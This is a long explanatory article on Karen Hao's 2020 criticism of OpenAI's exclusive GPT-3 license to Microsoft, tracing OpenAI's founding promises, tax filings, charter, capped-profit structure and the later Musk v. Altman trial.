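# Karen Hao's 2020 critique of OpenAI's exclusive GPT-3 license to Microsoft

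## What had OpenAI promised before it licensed GPT-3?

On 23 September 2020, the technology reporter Karen Hao argued in MIT Technology Review that OpenAI, a laboratory meant to benefit humanity, was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world". People still discuss her article, *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model*, because the same complaint returned in the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 and in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which went to trial in 2026.

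GPT-3 is a language model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, the yearly report that an American charity files with the Internal Revenue Service, lists the model at 175 billion parameters, against 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, together called its weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, alter it and study how it works. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights to itself and offered access through an API, an online interface where a developer sends in text and gets back the model's continuation.

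In an exclusive license, the owner of a technology permits one licensee to use it within a stated scope and agrees not to give anyone else the same permission. Microsoft (2020) announced on 22 September that it was getting an exclusive license to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. GeekWire reported that week that other companies could still use the model through the API, but only Microsoft would get the code.

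### The founding documents

In 2015, OpenAI's founders promised to publish research, spread the benefits of AI widely, and work free of any profit motive. These are easy to read as a single promise of "openness", but an organization can keep one without keeping the others. A company can sell a useful product worldwide and publish nothing about it, while a charity can publish every paper it writes without releasing its models.

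OpenAI (2015) made all three promises on one page, on 11 December. Its goal was to advance digital intelligence for the good of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and as a non-profit it aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as "papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. The publishing promise is the loosest, because encouraging researchers to publish does not oblige a laboratory to release anything in particular, and the founders wrote nothing about the weights of trained models. From the start, they also expected "to work with companies to research and deploy new technologies".

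The sentence on distribution has since changed. Ariel Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the press release with the ending "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same wording, taken from OpenAI's website at the time. The copy on the site today lacks the word "safely". This counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, because the original promise of wide distribution had a safety condition.

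The legal papers are firmer in places. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the certificate of incorporation of 8 December 2015. Under the certificate, the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" and is "not organized for the private gain of any person". The words "when applicable" leave a great deal to the directors' judgement, but the clause on private gain has no such qualification.

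OpenAI made its strongest promises in its September 2016 application to the IRS for tax exemption. It later gave the application to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. OpenAI wrote that it "does not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment" and that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organizations. It intended to make its research freely available to the public and share its software under open source licenses, while keeping ownership of any intellectual property it developed. Such ownership is compatible with open source licensing, but it also later allowed OpenAI to license GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft.

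The application described plans, which may change. Andrew Steinberg, a nonprofit lawyer, told the Associated Press that a charity must report changes to its plans and structure on its annual returns, and that OpenAI had done so. Still, someone who donated in 2016 based on that application would have had little reason to expect a commercial product four years later.

### The 2018 charter

OpenAI restated its principles in a charter in the spring of 2018. Its policy director, Jack Clark (2018), described the charter as recently published when he attached it to congressional testimony on 18 April. The principles now concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

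This rewriting changed all three of the 2015 promises. OpenAI said it was currently "publishing most of our AI research" but warned that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". On benefits, it committed to use any influence it gained over the deployment of AGI for everyone's good, and not to enable uses of AI or AGI that "unduly concentrate power". The first commitment concerns only AGI, which did not yet exist, while the second also covers ordinary AI.

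The easiest change to overlook is that the charter omits the phrase about financial return. OpenAI wrote instead that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning that it must put humanity's interests before its own. It expected to need "substantial resources", and it promised to act to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders "that could compromise broad benefit". Since it expected stakeholders with conflicting interests, OpenAI was probably getting ready to raise money, and it did so within about a year. It also made a commitment that few ordinary companies would make, which was to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first.

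OpenAI promised less in its charter than in its 2015 announcement, at least on publishing and profit, so anyone who judges the GPT-3 license by the charter alone is using a weaker standard.

### What left the tax filings, and when

The annual tax returns show when some of the changes were made. Each charity briefly describes its mission on the IRS form, and the IRS can use that description to judge whether the organization still deserves its tax exemption. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) extracted OpenAI's descriptions for every year from 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*.

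The 2016 answer contains all three promises. OpenAI repeated the phrase about financial return, hoped to see the benefits of AI "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", and added, "we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The 2018 return omits the sentence on sharing but keeps the other two promises. IRS data in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a page on the 2018 filing, and on its page for 2016 support Willison's account.

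| Return for tax year | Share plans openly | No need for financial return | Benefits spread as widely as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2018–2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | No | No | No |

The table lists the years the returns cover, but a charity can file a return long afterwards. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, signed the 2018 return on 15 November 2019, ten months before the GPT-3 license. The usual statement that OpenAI dropped the sentence "in 2018" is therefore misleading, because 2018 is only the year the return covers. The public could not have seen the deletion until after OpenAI had set up a for-profit company and taken Microsoft's money. As late as August 2017, OpenAI had used nearly the same words about open sharing in its registration with California.

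Critics often quote later edits alongside this one, although they have no bearing on what OpenAI had promised before September 2020. In the return for 2020, which Clark signed in November 2021, OpenAI shortened humanity "as a whole" to "humanity". In the 2021 return, it stopped describing its goal as helping the world build safe AI and wrote that it would develop and deploy the technology itself. It added the word "safely" for 2022. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 cut the statement to one sentence, on ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and the phrase about financial return was gone. Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed that return on 17 November 2025, after the restructuring, and it lists the charity as the OpenAI Foundation.

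Press accounts of these edits contain some errors. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) printed six versions of the statement, which means it changed five times, not six. Gioino also wrote that "safely" had been in every earlier filing. The filings had mentioned "safe AI technology" from the start, but "safely" first appeared in the 2022 return.

### From research to product

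GPT-2 was the first hard test of OpenAI's promise to publish. In February 2019 OpenAI released a paper on the model but withheld the full version, citing the danger that people would use it to write deceptive or abusive text at scale. It immediately released a small version with less than a tenth of the parameters, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model, including its weights, in November. By then, OpenAI had shown that it might publish a paper without releasing the full model.

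OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019, a few weeks after the GPT-2 paper. It explained its reasons most fully in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. The letter is advocacy, since OpenAI was defending a later change of structure against a group of nonprofits and labor leaders. OpenAI argued that progress in AI had turned out to depend on computing power, and that donations could never pay for enough of it. GPT-3, for instance, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released only two years earlier.

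The tax data give that argument some support. In 2015 OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. According to the Civic Intelligence figures, the charity's revenue from 2016 to 2018 totaled about $97 million, and in 2018 it spent slightly more than it took in. The accounts don't show whether the backers would have given more if OpenAI had pressed them.

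The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, OpenAI LP, which adopted the nonprofit's mission. Investors and employees could profit up to a limit, which for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the limit would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that the duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that the company might never make one. The nonprofit still existed and controlled the company, so The Batch's *GPT-3 for All* oversimplified when it described OpenAI as having gone from a nonprofit institute to a for-profit company.

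In 2015, OpenAI announced that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." It still met the literal terms of that promise after it took investors, because the company they invested in owed them no profit. But the company attracted capital by offering people a chance of very large returns, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the announcement. The promise also remained in the nonprofit's paperwork while the work moved to the company. The nonprofit reported 113 employees for 2018 and 11 for 2020, so most of the staff evidently worked for the company by the time OpenAI built GPT-3.

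When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI said that it needed a great deal of capital for computing. The obvious way to cover the cost was to build a product, it explained, but that would mean changing its focus. It intended instead to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, meaning whatever it developed on the way to AGI, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI had therefore disclosed its plan to license technology fourteen months before the GPT-3 deal, but it had not said that a license would be exclusive, since a preferred partner need not be the only one.

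OpenAI said in 2016 that it had no plans for commercial products, but it launched one three months before the Microsoft license. It described GPT-3 in a research paper in May 2020, without releasing the weights, and opened an API for it in June. OpenAI (2020) called the API its "first commercial product" and reported tens of thousands of applications for access by September. At this stage OpenAI chose which developers could use the API, set the rules for its use, and reviewed every app before it went live. On its 2020 tax return, OpenAI listed the API among the charity's accomplishments, as a way to explore "the strengths and limits of its technologies in the real world".

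## What did the license give Microsoft, and what did the article argue?

Microsoft and OpenAI each announced the deal on 22 September 2020. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, put "exclusively license" in his headline, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't contain the word "exclusive". OpenAI wrote that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services", and that the deal had "no impact" on access through the API. A customer who read only OpenAI's announcement wouldn't have learned that other companies couldn't get a license.

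Scott wrote mostly about access. He said the license would help Microsoft expand its Azure platform in a way that "democratizes AI technology", and that the platform should be available to "researchers, entrepreneurs, hobbyists, businesses". Democratizing a technology in this sense means letting anyone become a customer. Customers get no copy of the model and no say in how its owner runs it, so Scott could apply the word to an exclusive license without contradiction, though it makes the arrangement sound more open than it is. He also wrote that spreading the benefits fairly would take more effort "than any one large technology company can bring to bear", an odd claim to make when announcing an exclusive deal.

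### What each party could do the next day

Almost nothing changed immediately for start-ups. The API was in beta testing with a waiting list, as InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) noted, but companies that OpenAI had already admitted could keep sending text to GPT-3 and building products on the replies. Replika, which makes a chatbot companion, and Reddit were working with OpenAI on GPT-3 by July, before OpenAI had set its prices, according to Axios' *Meet the AI that can write* (2020). OpenAI also offered developers some tools for customizing the model. Tech Brew's *Microsoft Will Exclusively License OpenAI’s GPT-3 Model* (2020) therefore counted the continued access as good news for start-ups.

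But a start-up couldn't get the weights, so it couldn't run GPT-3 on its own machines, move it to another cloud service, or keep an old version if OpenAI changed or withdrew the one it relied on. OpenAI had imposed those limits in June, before the license. The license presumably meant that however large the start-up grew, it could no longer hope to buy from OpenAI what Microsoft had bought, and it might one day have to compete with Microsoft products that used the same model.

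An outside researcher could read the GPT-3 paper, download the older GPT-2, and, with API access, test how GPT-3 responded to different inputs. Much research needs only a model's inputs and outputs. VentureBeat reported that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, had found evidence that GPT-3 could make primitive analogies. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had found that extremists could use its fluent text to radicalize people. But a researcher who wanted to find out how GPT-3 arrived at an analogy, or to repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, would need the weights. OpenAI had not released them before the license either, but the deal gave it a new reason to withhold them, since Microsoft's exclusive right would be worth little once anyone could download the model.

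Microsoft could build GPT-3 into its own software and sell the results, although Scott named no products. Microsoft's own largest language model, Turing-NLG, had come out in February with 17 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as GPT-3. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Verge that the license gave it unique access to GPT-3's "underlying code". Statt concluded in *Microsoft exclusively licenses OpenAI’s groundbreaking GPT-3 text generation model* that only Microsoft would benefit from the advances behind the model. That goes too far, because OpenAI had described its methods in a public paper and a rival with enough money could try to repeat them.

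GPT-3's weights were probably already on Microsoft's machines before September, because OpenAI had trained the model on Azure and served the API from there. If so, the license mainly gave Microsoft permission to use them.

### What the companies left out

InfoQ reported that the two companies had not disclosed the contract's terms. Without them, the word "exclusive" doesn't make clear what Microsoft received. Lawyers often use it for a license that shuts out even the owner, but this one didn't, because OpenAI continued to offer GPT-3 through the API. Microsoft's exclusive right must have been to the model itself, with API customers limited to its output. Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI’s GPT-3* (2020) also noted that the extent of the exclusivity was uncertain.

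Outsiders could not tell how much Microsoft had paid beyond its 2019 investment, if anything, or how long the license would last. They also did not know whether the license covered later versions of GPT-3, whether OpenAI had given up the right to publish the weights, or whether Microsoft had to follow the rules that OpenAI imposed on API customers. OpenAI could cut off an API customer who misused the model, but it would have no such technical control over a company that ran its own copy.

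Under the 2019 investment agreement, Microsoft was to package the technology it licensed from OpenAI and sell it to partners, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI described the new license as part of that multiyear partnership. The companies may therefore have been carrying out the 2019 agreement in September 2020 rather than making a new one, and Microsoft may well have expected to resell GPT-3 as well as use it.

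### The article's case

Hao's article appeared the next day in MIT Technology Review. It is a news brief of just over 400 words, with a short label above each part. Standard citations credit Hao, although some feed copies name an editor, Niall Firth. The magazine's page *Karen Hao* describes her as its senior AI reporter, covering the technology's ethics and social impact.

The article's subtitle is harsher than its text. The subtitle's claim that OpenAI was now "simply" benefiting a rich company suggests that nobody else gained anything, but Hao explained a few lines later that OpenAI would keep the API open to "chosen users". She described the license as exclusive in that only Microsoft would have GPT-3's "underlying code", so that it could "embed, repurpose, and modify the model as it pleases".

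Microsoft's spokesperson also used the phrase "underlying code", which blurs the difference between a model's code and its weights. The code defines the network's structure and how to train and run it. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and GPT-3's take up about 350 gigabytes. A company with only the code would have to train the model again, which InfoQ estimated would cost between $4.6 million and $12 million. Microsoft needed the weights to use and modify GPT-3 itself, so Hao's description of what it could do makes sense only if the license included them. It very probably did, but neither company said so in its announcement.

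Hao then gave a short history of OpenAI to show that the deal had been "a long time coming". She wrote that OpenAI "raised its initial billion dollars" on the premise that it would pursue AI for humanity's benefit, but its backers had pledged that sum and paid only a small part of it. The nonprofit's revenue from 2016 to 2018 was $97 million, so even if all of it came from those backers, they had paid less than a tenth of the pledge by the end of 2018. The Batch's *OpenAI Under Fire* had more carefully described the sum as a "$1 billion initial commitment".

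By treating the founders' billion-dollar pledge as money received, Hao obscured the best explanation for OpenAI's turn to Microsoft, which is that OpenAI had received only a fraction of that amount. A laboratory that had already spent a billion dollars of donations would look greedy, or at least extravagant, for seeking another billion. Hao also called the 2019 deal OpenAI's "second billion-dollar investment from Microsoft", although it was Microsoft's first. She evidently counted the pledge as the first billion. She added that Microsoft paid partly in cash and partly in Azure credits, so OpenAI would use some of the investment to run its work on Microsoft's own computers.

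Hao wrote that OpenAI "chose not to release" GPT-2 in early 2019, and that many people suspected it of wanting to keep open the possibility of selling licenses later. She didn't mention that OpenAI released the full model that November, after seeing "no strong evidence of misuse", so a reader would reasonably conclude that it was still being withheld. The omission counts against her because OpenAI had little left to license once anyone could download GPT-2 for free. The suspicion may still have been right about OpenAI's thinking in February 2019, and the episode did get the public used to a lab withholding its models.

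### Altman's messages and the February profile

The article's most newsworthy claim is that in the months after Microsoft invested, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began to stress in "internal messaging" that OpenAI had to commercialize its technology to keep its work going. Hao did not quote any of the messages or name a source.

If Hao was right, Altman had changed course quickly. In the spring of 2019, the journalist Connie Loizos asked him at a public event how OpenAI would earn money. According to the AI Now Institute (2024), Altman replied, "We have no current plans to make revenue," and said OpenAI had made investors only a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to pay them back. The audience laughed. About a year later, OpenAI had a commercial product and explained on the API's question-and-answer page, as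 InfoQ noted, that selling such products helped secure the money it needed. OpenAI was by then telling the public much the same thing that Altman, according to Hao, was telling the staff, which makes her report easy to believe but a little less surprising.

Hao had probably learned of the messages while reporting an earlier and much longer article, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), published in February. It drew on three days at OpenAI's office and nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and other experts. Many of the current and former employees spoke only anonymously, because they lacked permission or feared retaliation. Hao found a "misalignment" between what OpenAI said in public and how it worked in private. She wrote that competition and the growing need for money had eroded its founding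 ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration, and she described a laboratory "obsessed with maintaining secrecy, protecting its image, and retaining the loyalty of its employees".

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) relates that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they followed its charter, and that its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, could recite it "like scripture". Citing the profile, The Batch reported that OpenAI had kept some projects quiet, made employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidden them to talk to the press. Hao did not conclude that the mission was a sham. She wrote that half of the staff were betting that AGI would arrive within 15 years, and people who believe that have an obvious reason to want money quickly.

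In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, two participants criticized the profile's tone. One endorsed computer scientist Rao Kambhampati's view that it had the tone of a hit piece without an actual hit. The other agreed that the tone was more accusing than the content, but thought two of the criticisms were reasonable: people will expect openness from a laboratory that calls itself OpenAI, whatever it has since written in its charter, and OpenAI did tend to exaggerate in its press releases.

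The objection about tone is partly fair, since readers can't check anonymous accounts of a workplace. The GPT-3 license seven months later is consistent with what Hao had reported about financial pressure, but it isn't evidence either way about secrecy or loyalty among the staff.

### The prediction and the argument about power

In September, Hao followed her history with a forecast that GPT-3 "likely won't be the only model" OpenAI would license exclusively to Microsoft. She then wrote, without the "likely", that "it's only the first". She cited no plan for a second license, but her guess was reasonable because OpenAI had already named Microsoft its preferred partner and would need even more computing power for its next models. OpenAI had said only that it would offer "future models" through its own API, which it could do while also licensing them to Microsoft.

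She ended by arguing that the wealthiest companies shape both AI research and the algorithms that affect everyone else, because the most advanced methods need enormous computing power that increasingly only those companies can afford. Governments could fund academic laboratories to keep up, but the United States had struggled to find the foresight and coordination. OpenAI had seemed to offer an alternative that relied on "neither corporate nor government dollars", but it no longer did. Hao had raised the same worry in February, when she wrote that the expense of AI systems "tends to concentrate their power in the hands of a few", words that appear in Slashdot's post of the same title (2020).

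Training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days, each a day's work for a machine that does a million billion calculations a second. Microsoft's supercomputer for OpenAI had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics chips. But the top estimate for the training run was $12 million, which a charity with OpenAI's revenue could easily afford. The estimate leaves out staff, failed experiments and the supercomputer itself, but it shows that GPT-3 alone was not yet something only the richest companies could pay for. Hao's case rests more on the trend. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, released only a year earlier, and another such jump would have put the cost far beyond any charity's means.

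High computing costs limit who can train a model like GPT-3, while an exclusive license limits who can use it after someone has paid for the training. Hao treated the two as one problem. OpenAI needed a rich partner because of the computing costs, but it did not have to make that partner the only licensee. It could have licensed the model to several companies or published the weights.

### The reaction that week

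Hao's subtitle spread more widely than her argument. GeekWire and Legal IT Insider quoted it within days, and Legal IT Insider added that it was hard to see how the deal fitted OpenAI's mission to benefit "all of humanity". Musk complained on Twitter that Microsoft had in effect captured OpenAI. Fortune (2020) quoted his post in brackets after remarking that the deal made sense given Microsoft's investment.

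InfoQ found many commenters joking that OpenAI should change its name to "ClosedAI". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, made the same joke to GeekWire and added that "for all intents and purposes they are a for-profit company". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, disagreed, telling GeekWire that OpenAI was still working to benefit humanity and had become more commercial to compete with corporate laboratories. The deal also made practical sense, because Microsoft was better equipped to handle licensing.

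Domingos doubted that GPT-3 was a fundamental advance, since OpenAI had only scaled up existing technology. A month earlier, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning, and a co-author had written in MIT Technology Review that GPT-3's comprehension of the world was "often seriously off", so nobody could really trust its output. Such doubts make the license look less important, but Domingos's point also supports Hao's argument. If OpenAI got its results by scaling up a known method, then money for computing mattered more than ideas, and the companies with the most money had the advantage she described.

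People who hoped to build on GPT-3 had more practical worries. Greg Gottesman of Pioneer Square Labs, a Seattle firm that creates start-ups, was making several prototypes with it and told GeekWire, "our hope is that the platform will remain open". InfoQ quoted a user of the technology forum Hacker News who wondered if the whole business was "bound to go nowhere", because researchers might match GPT-3 with smaller, cheaper open models within a year.

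## Did the license break OpenAI's promises?

People who joked about "ClosedAI" were complaining that OpenAI had stopped sharing its work and that it was now working for Microsoft. OpenAI can defend the API fairly well against the first complaint, but the exclusive license is harder to defend against either.

### Why OpenAI kept its models closed

OpenAI had defended keeping models closed before it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. When it launched its API in June, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models behind it. First, selling access would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except big companies could use them directly, while small businesses could use an API. Third, OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the API, but could not take back a model that people had already downloaded.

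The argument about misuse is a good one, and OpenAI had a review process to support it. Before approving an app, OpenAI asked who would use it and how open-ended it was, because an app that turns any prompt into large amounts of text would be useful to spammers. Developers could make an app safer by having a person check the output or by capping its length. Nobody can enforce such conditions on a model file that anyone can copy. But this control also limited researchers' access. OpenAI ran an access program for academics, including some who studied misuse, and it had tens of thousands of applicants but admitted very few at first.

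The argument about size is weaker. It is a reason to offer an API, but not to withhold the weights, since OpenAI could have offered the API and released the weights too. A small business using the API would have lost nothing if a university could also download GPT-3. When OpenAI later defended the decision in a comment on open-weight models to the NTIA, an American government agency, it quoted its reasons about revenue and misuse but not the one about size.

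Revenue was a real reason, but it fits badly with what OpenAI wrote on an early "About" page, when it had 60 full-time staff: that it would "not keep information private for private benefit". It expected to keep some technologies private eventually, but only over safety concerns. By that rule, OpenAI could withhold GPT-3 to prevent misuse, but not to enrich investors. OpenAI could reply that the API's revenue paid for a charitable mission, because a nonprofit controlled the company that earned it. That is a reasonable defense of the API, even if some of the money might one day go to investors.

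The 2018 charter only partly helps OpenAI. In it, OpenAI warned that it would publish less, so a closed model two years later should not have been a shock. But OpenAI gave safety and security as the reasons, not a wish to sell its models.

### Why an exclusive license needs more defence

OpenAI's three reasons justify the license much less well than they justify the API. Fear of misuse explains why OpenAI would not publish the weights, but not why it would promise them to a single company. Once Microsoft could run GPT-3 itself, licensing it to a second company vetted by OpenAI would have added some risk, but far less than letting everyone download it.

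The argument about size was that only large companies could use the model directly. But the license shut out some large companies, including Google and Amazon, and excluding them did not benefit small businesses.

The remaining explanation for the exclusivity is money. Microsoft would presumably pay more for a model that its competitors could not get, or it may have made exclusivity a condition of its 2019 investment. Neither company explained this in its announcement. If OpenAI could not have raised the money another way, it can defend the license on financial grounds, but not with the safety argument it used for the API.

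Fortune (2025) reported Altman's admission that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing its technology. By then OpenAI was planning an open-weight model of its own. Altman was judging the company's strategy, and his admission does not show that it broke a promise.

### The Sutskever email

OpenAI has also argued that its critics misunderstand what the "open" in its name originally meant. In March 2024, in reply to a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI (2024) published some of its founders' emails. In one from January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Sutskever wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

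The email makes it hard for Musk to claim that OpenAI deceived him on this point, but it doesn't settle what OpenAI promised everyone else. Sutskever wrote it privately, a few weeks after OpenAI had said publicly that it would encourage its researchers to publish. The public did not see the email for eight years, so until then people could rely only on what OpenAI had said publicly.

OpenAI also kept promising openness after the email, in its IRS application eight months later and again in its filings in 2017. If the founders already regarded openness as temporary, they should have said so in those documents, and the email makes the omission look worse.

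OpenAI's post leaves out the end of Sutskever's sentence, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces in full. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, because it would help with recruitment. So he expected OpenAI to be open for some years, partly for tactical reasons.

The email doesn't fit the GPT-3 deal very well. Sutskever said it was fine to keep the science private as long as everyone shared in the results. With GPT-3, OpenAI published much of the science in a paper but gave Microsoft special rights to the model. Hao complained that the benefits were going to Microsoft, which would be a serious objection under Sutskever's definition of "open". OpenAI's best answer to her is the API, which let other people benefit from GPT-3 too, although on worse terms than Microsoft got.

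### The need for money

OpenAI can cite Musk in defending its record on its nonprofit purpose. It says its leaders realized in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. By its own count, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In December 2018, after he had left, Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that even several hundred million would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

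The emails also show how the billion-dollar pledge came about. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce a much larger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI chose these emails to defend itself in court, so they may be one-sided about the negotiations, but Musk's opinion of the cost is clear enough. A laboratory that wanted to compete with Google could not have funded itself with donations of this size.

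OpenAI's other defence is nonprofit control and the cap on investors' returns. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Musk testified at the 2026 trial that a charity could let investors into a subsidiary without betraying its mission, as long as the cap on their returns was low enough to be meaningful. The cap would have been a weak limit if the first investors' 100-fold maximum applied to Microsoft's first $1 billion, because Microsoft could then have received $100 billion before the nonprofit got the excess.

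The cap has another weakness, which matters more for the license. It limited what investors could earn from their stake in OpenAI, but presumably not what Microsoft could earn by putting GPT-3 into its own software, so OpenAI can't cite the cap as a safeguard on the license.

Nonprofit control should have been the better safeguard, since the board could in principle have refused the deal. Law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) argue in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the nonprofit kept its formal powers while the commercial subsidiary became the real decision-maker. Their main example is from November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman but he returned within five days under pressure from Microsoft and the staff. By then Microsoft had invested far more than it had in 2020, so the episode is weak evidence about the board's power when OpenAI licensed GPT-3.

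### Dependence on one company

OpenAI had already refused to depend on one rich backer. In late 2017 Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. OpenAI says it turned him down because giving any individual absolute control would have been against its mission. It also declined to merge with his car company, Tesla. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, had recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla. He warned that any other big technology company might have "incompatible company DNA", according to Lopatto and Robertson's (2026) live blog of the trial for The Verge.

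In some ways Microsoft's terms were much better than Musk's. Microsoft did not take over the board, and OpenAI could still sell GPT-3 through its API. But Microsoft was now OpenAI's investor, its cloud supplier and the only company with a license to its best model. OpenAI's need for computing power is a good reason for the investment and the cloud deal. It justifies the exclusive license only if Microsoft would otherwise have refused to pay, and nobody outside the two companies could tell whether it would have.

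Some people inside OpenAI apparently had not known how much Altman had promised Microsoft in the 2019 deal. In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao reports that this stunned members of the safety staff. According to her chapter *Gods and Demons*, Dario Amodei, who left to co-found the rival company Anthropic, regarded Altman's "lack of transparency on the Microsoft deal" as part of a pattern of alarming and immoral behavior. If Hao is right, the GPT-3 license may have followed from commitments that Altman had made a year earlier without properly informing his colleagues.

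This account deserves some weight, but it isn't settled. Neither OpenAI nor Altman cooperated with the book, so it lacks their version of the 2019 negotiations, and Altman has publicly criticized it. Amodei and his co-founders compete with OpenAI and had fallen out with Altman, which gives them a motive to remember the deal unkindly, though they were in a position to know about it.

Others have questioned Hao's accuracy. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has written that, in his experience, she is not a reliable source on Anthropic, but he gave no details, and his remark concerns a different company. According to Wikipedia's article on *Empire of AI*, the book won a National Book Critics Circle Award, and Hao admitted overstating a Chilean data center's water use by a factor of 1,000 because of a unit conversion error. That mistake was serious, but it is weak evidence about the reliability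 of her interviews with OpenAI's staff.

### Musk's post in court

Musk's federal lawsuit came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by putting money given for a charitable purpose to other uses. He also accused them of unjust enrichment and Microsoft of aiding the breach.

In October, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to rule in its favor without a trial, and in January she refused. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), Musk claimed that he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. She found the evidence for this unclear, but good enough for a jury to consider. She also cited a private note from November 2017, in which Brockman wrote "cannot say that we are committed to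 the non-profit" and added that if OpenAI became a for-profit business three months later, "then it was a lie".

On 24 September 2020, two days after Microsoft announced its exclusive GPT-3 license, Elon Musk joined a Twitter thread about the deal. He wrote that it seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026). Each period began when he knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. He filed this case against OpenAI on 5 August 2024, so the first claim was too late if he knew or should have known about it before 5 August 2021, and the second was too late if he did before 5 August 2022. He added Microsoft in November 2024, and Microsoft argued that its cutoff was November 2021. If the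 three-year period began with his September 2020 post, it ended in September 2023, more than ten months before he filed this case.

Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, first got Musk to acknowledge earlier testimony that he was "literal" and said what he meant. Cohen then showed the jury the post and pressed Musk to agree that he had fully understood in 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. Musk answered that he had meant what he wrote at the time, but that Altman had later reassured him that OpenAI was still on mission and free to release its technology to the public. Lopatto and Robertson reported that, near the end of the cross-examination, Musk also said he had told Altman that the Microsoft deal made OpenAI look "hypocritical" and that the company should at least change its name.

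Musk testified that Altman said OpenAI was free to release its technology. If Altman did say that, the license may have let OpenAI publish GPT-3's weights whenever it liked. Neither company mentioned such a right when they announced the deal. But Musk was recalling a private conversation at a time when he needed a good reason for having waited, so his testimony alone does not establish what the contract allowed.

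The time limit led Musk to play down his own criticism of the license. He testified that he had at first thought OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft was consistent with the charity's mission, and that he had no basis for suing earlier. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, he claimed to have recognized the breach only in late 2022, because of Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI. Cohen could use the post without agreeing with it, because he had to show only that Musk believed Microsoft had captured OpenAI.

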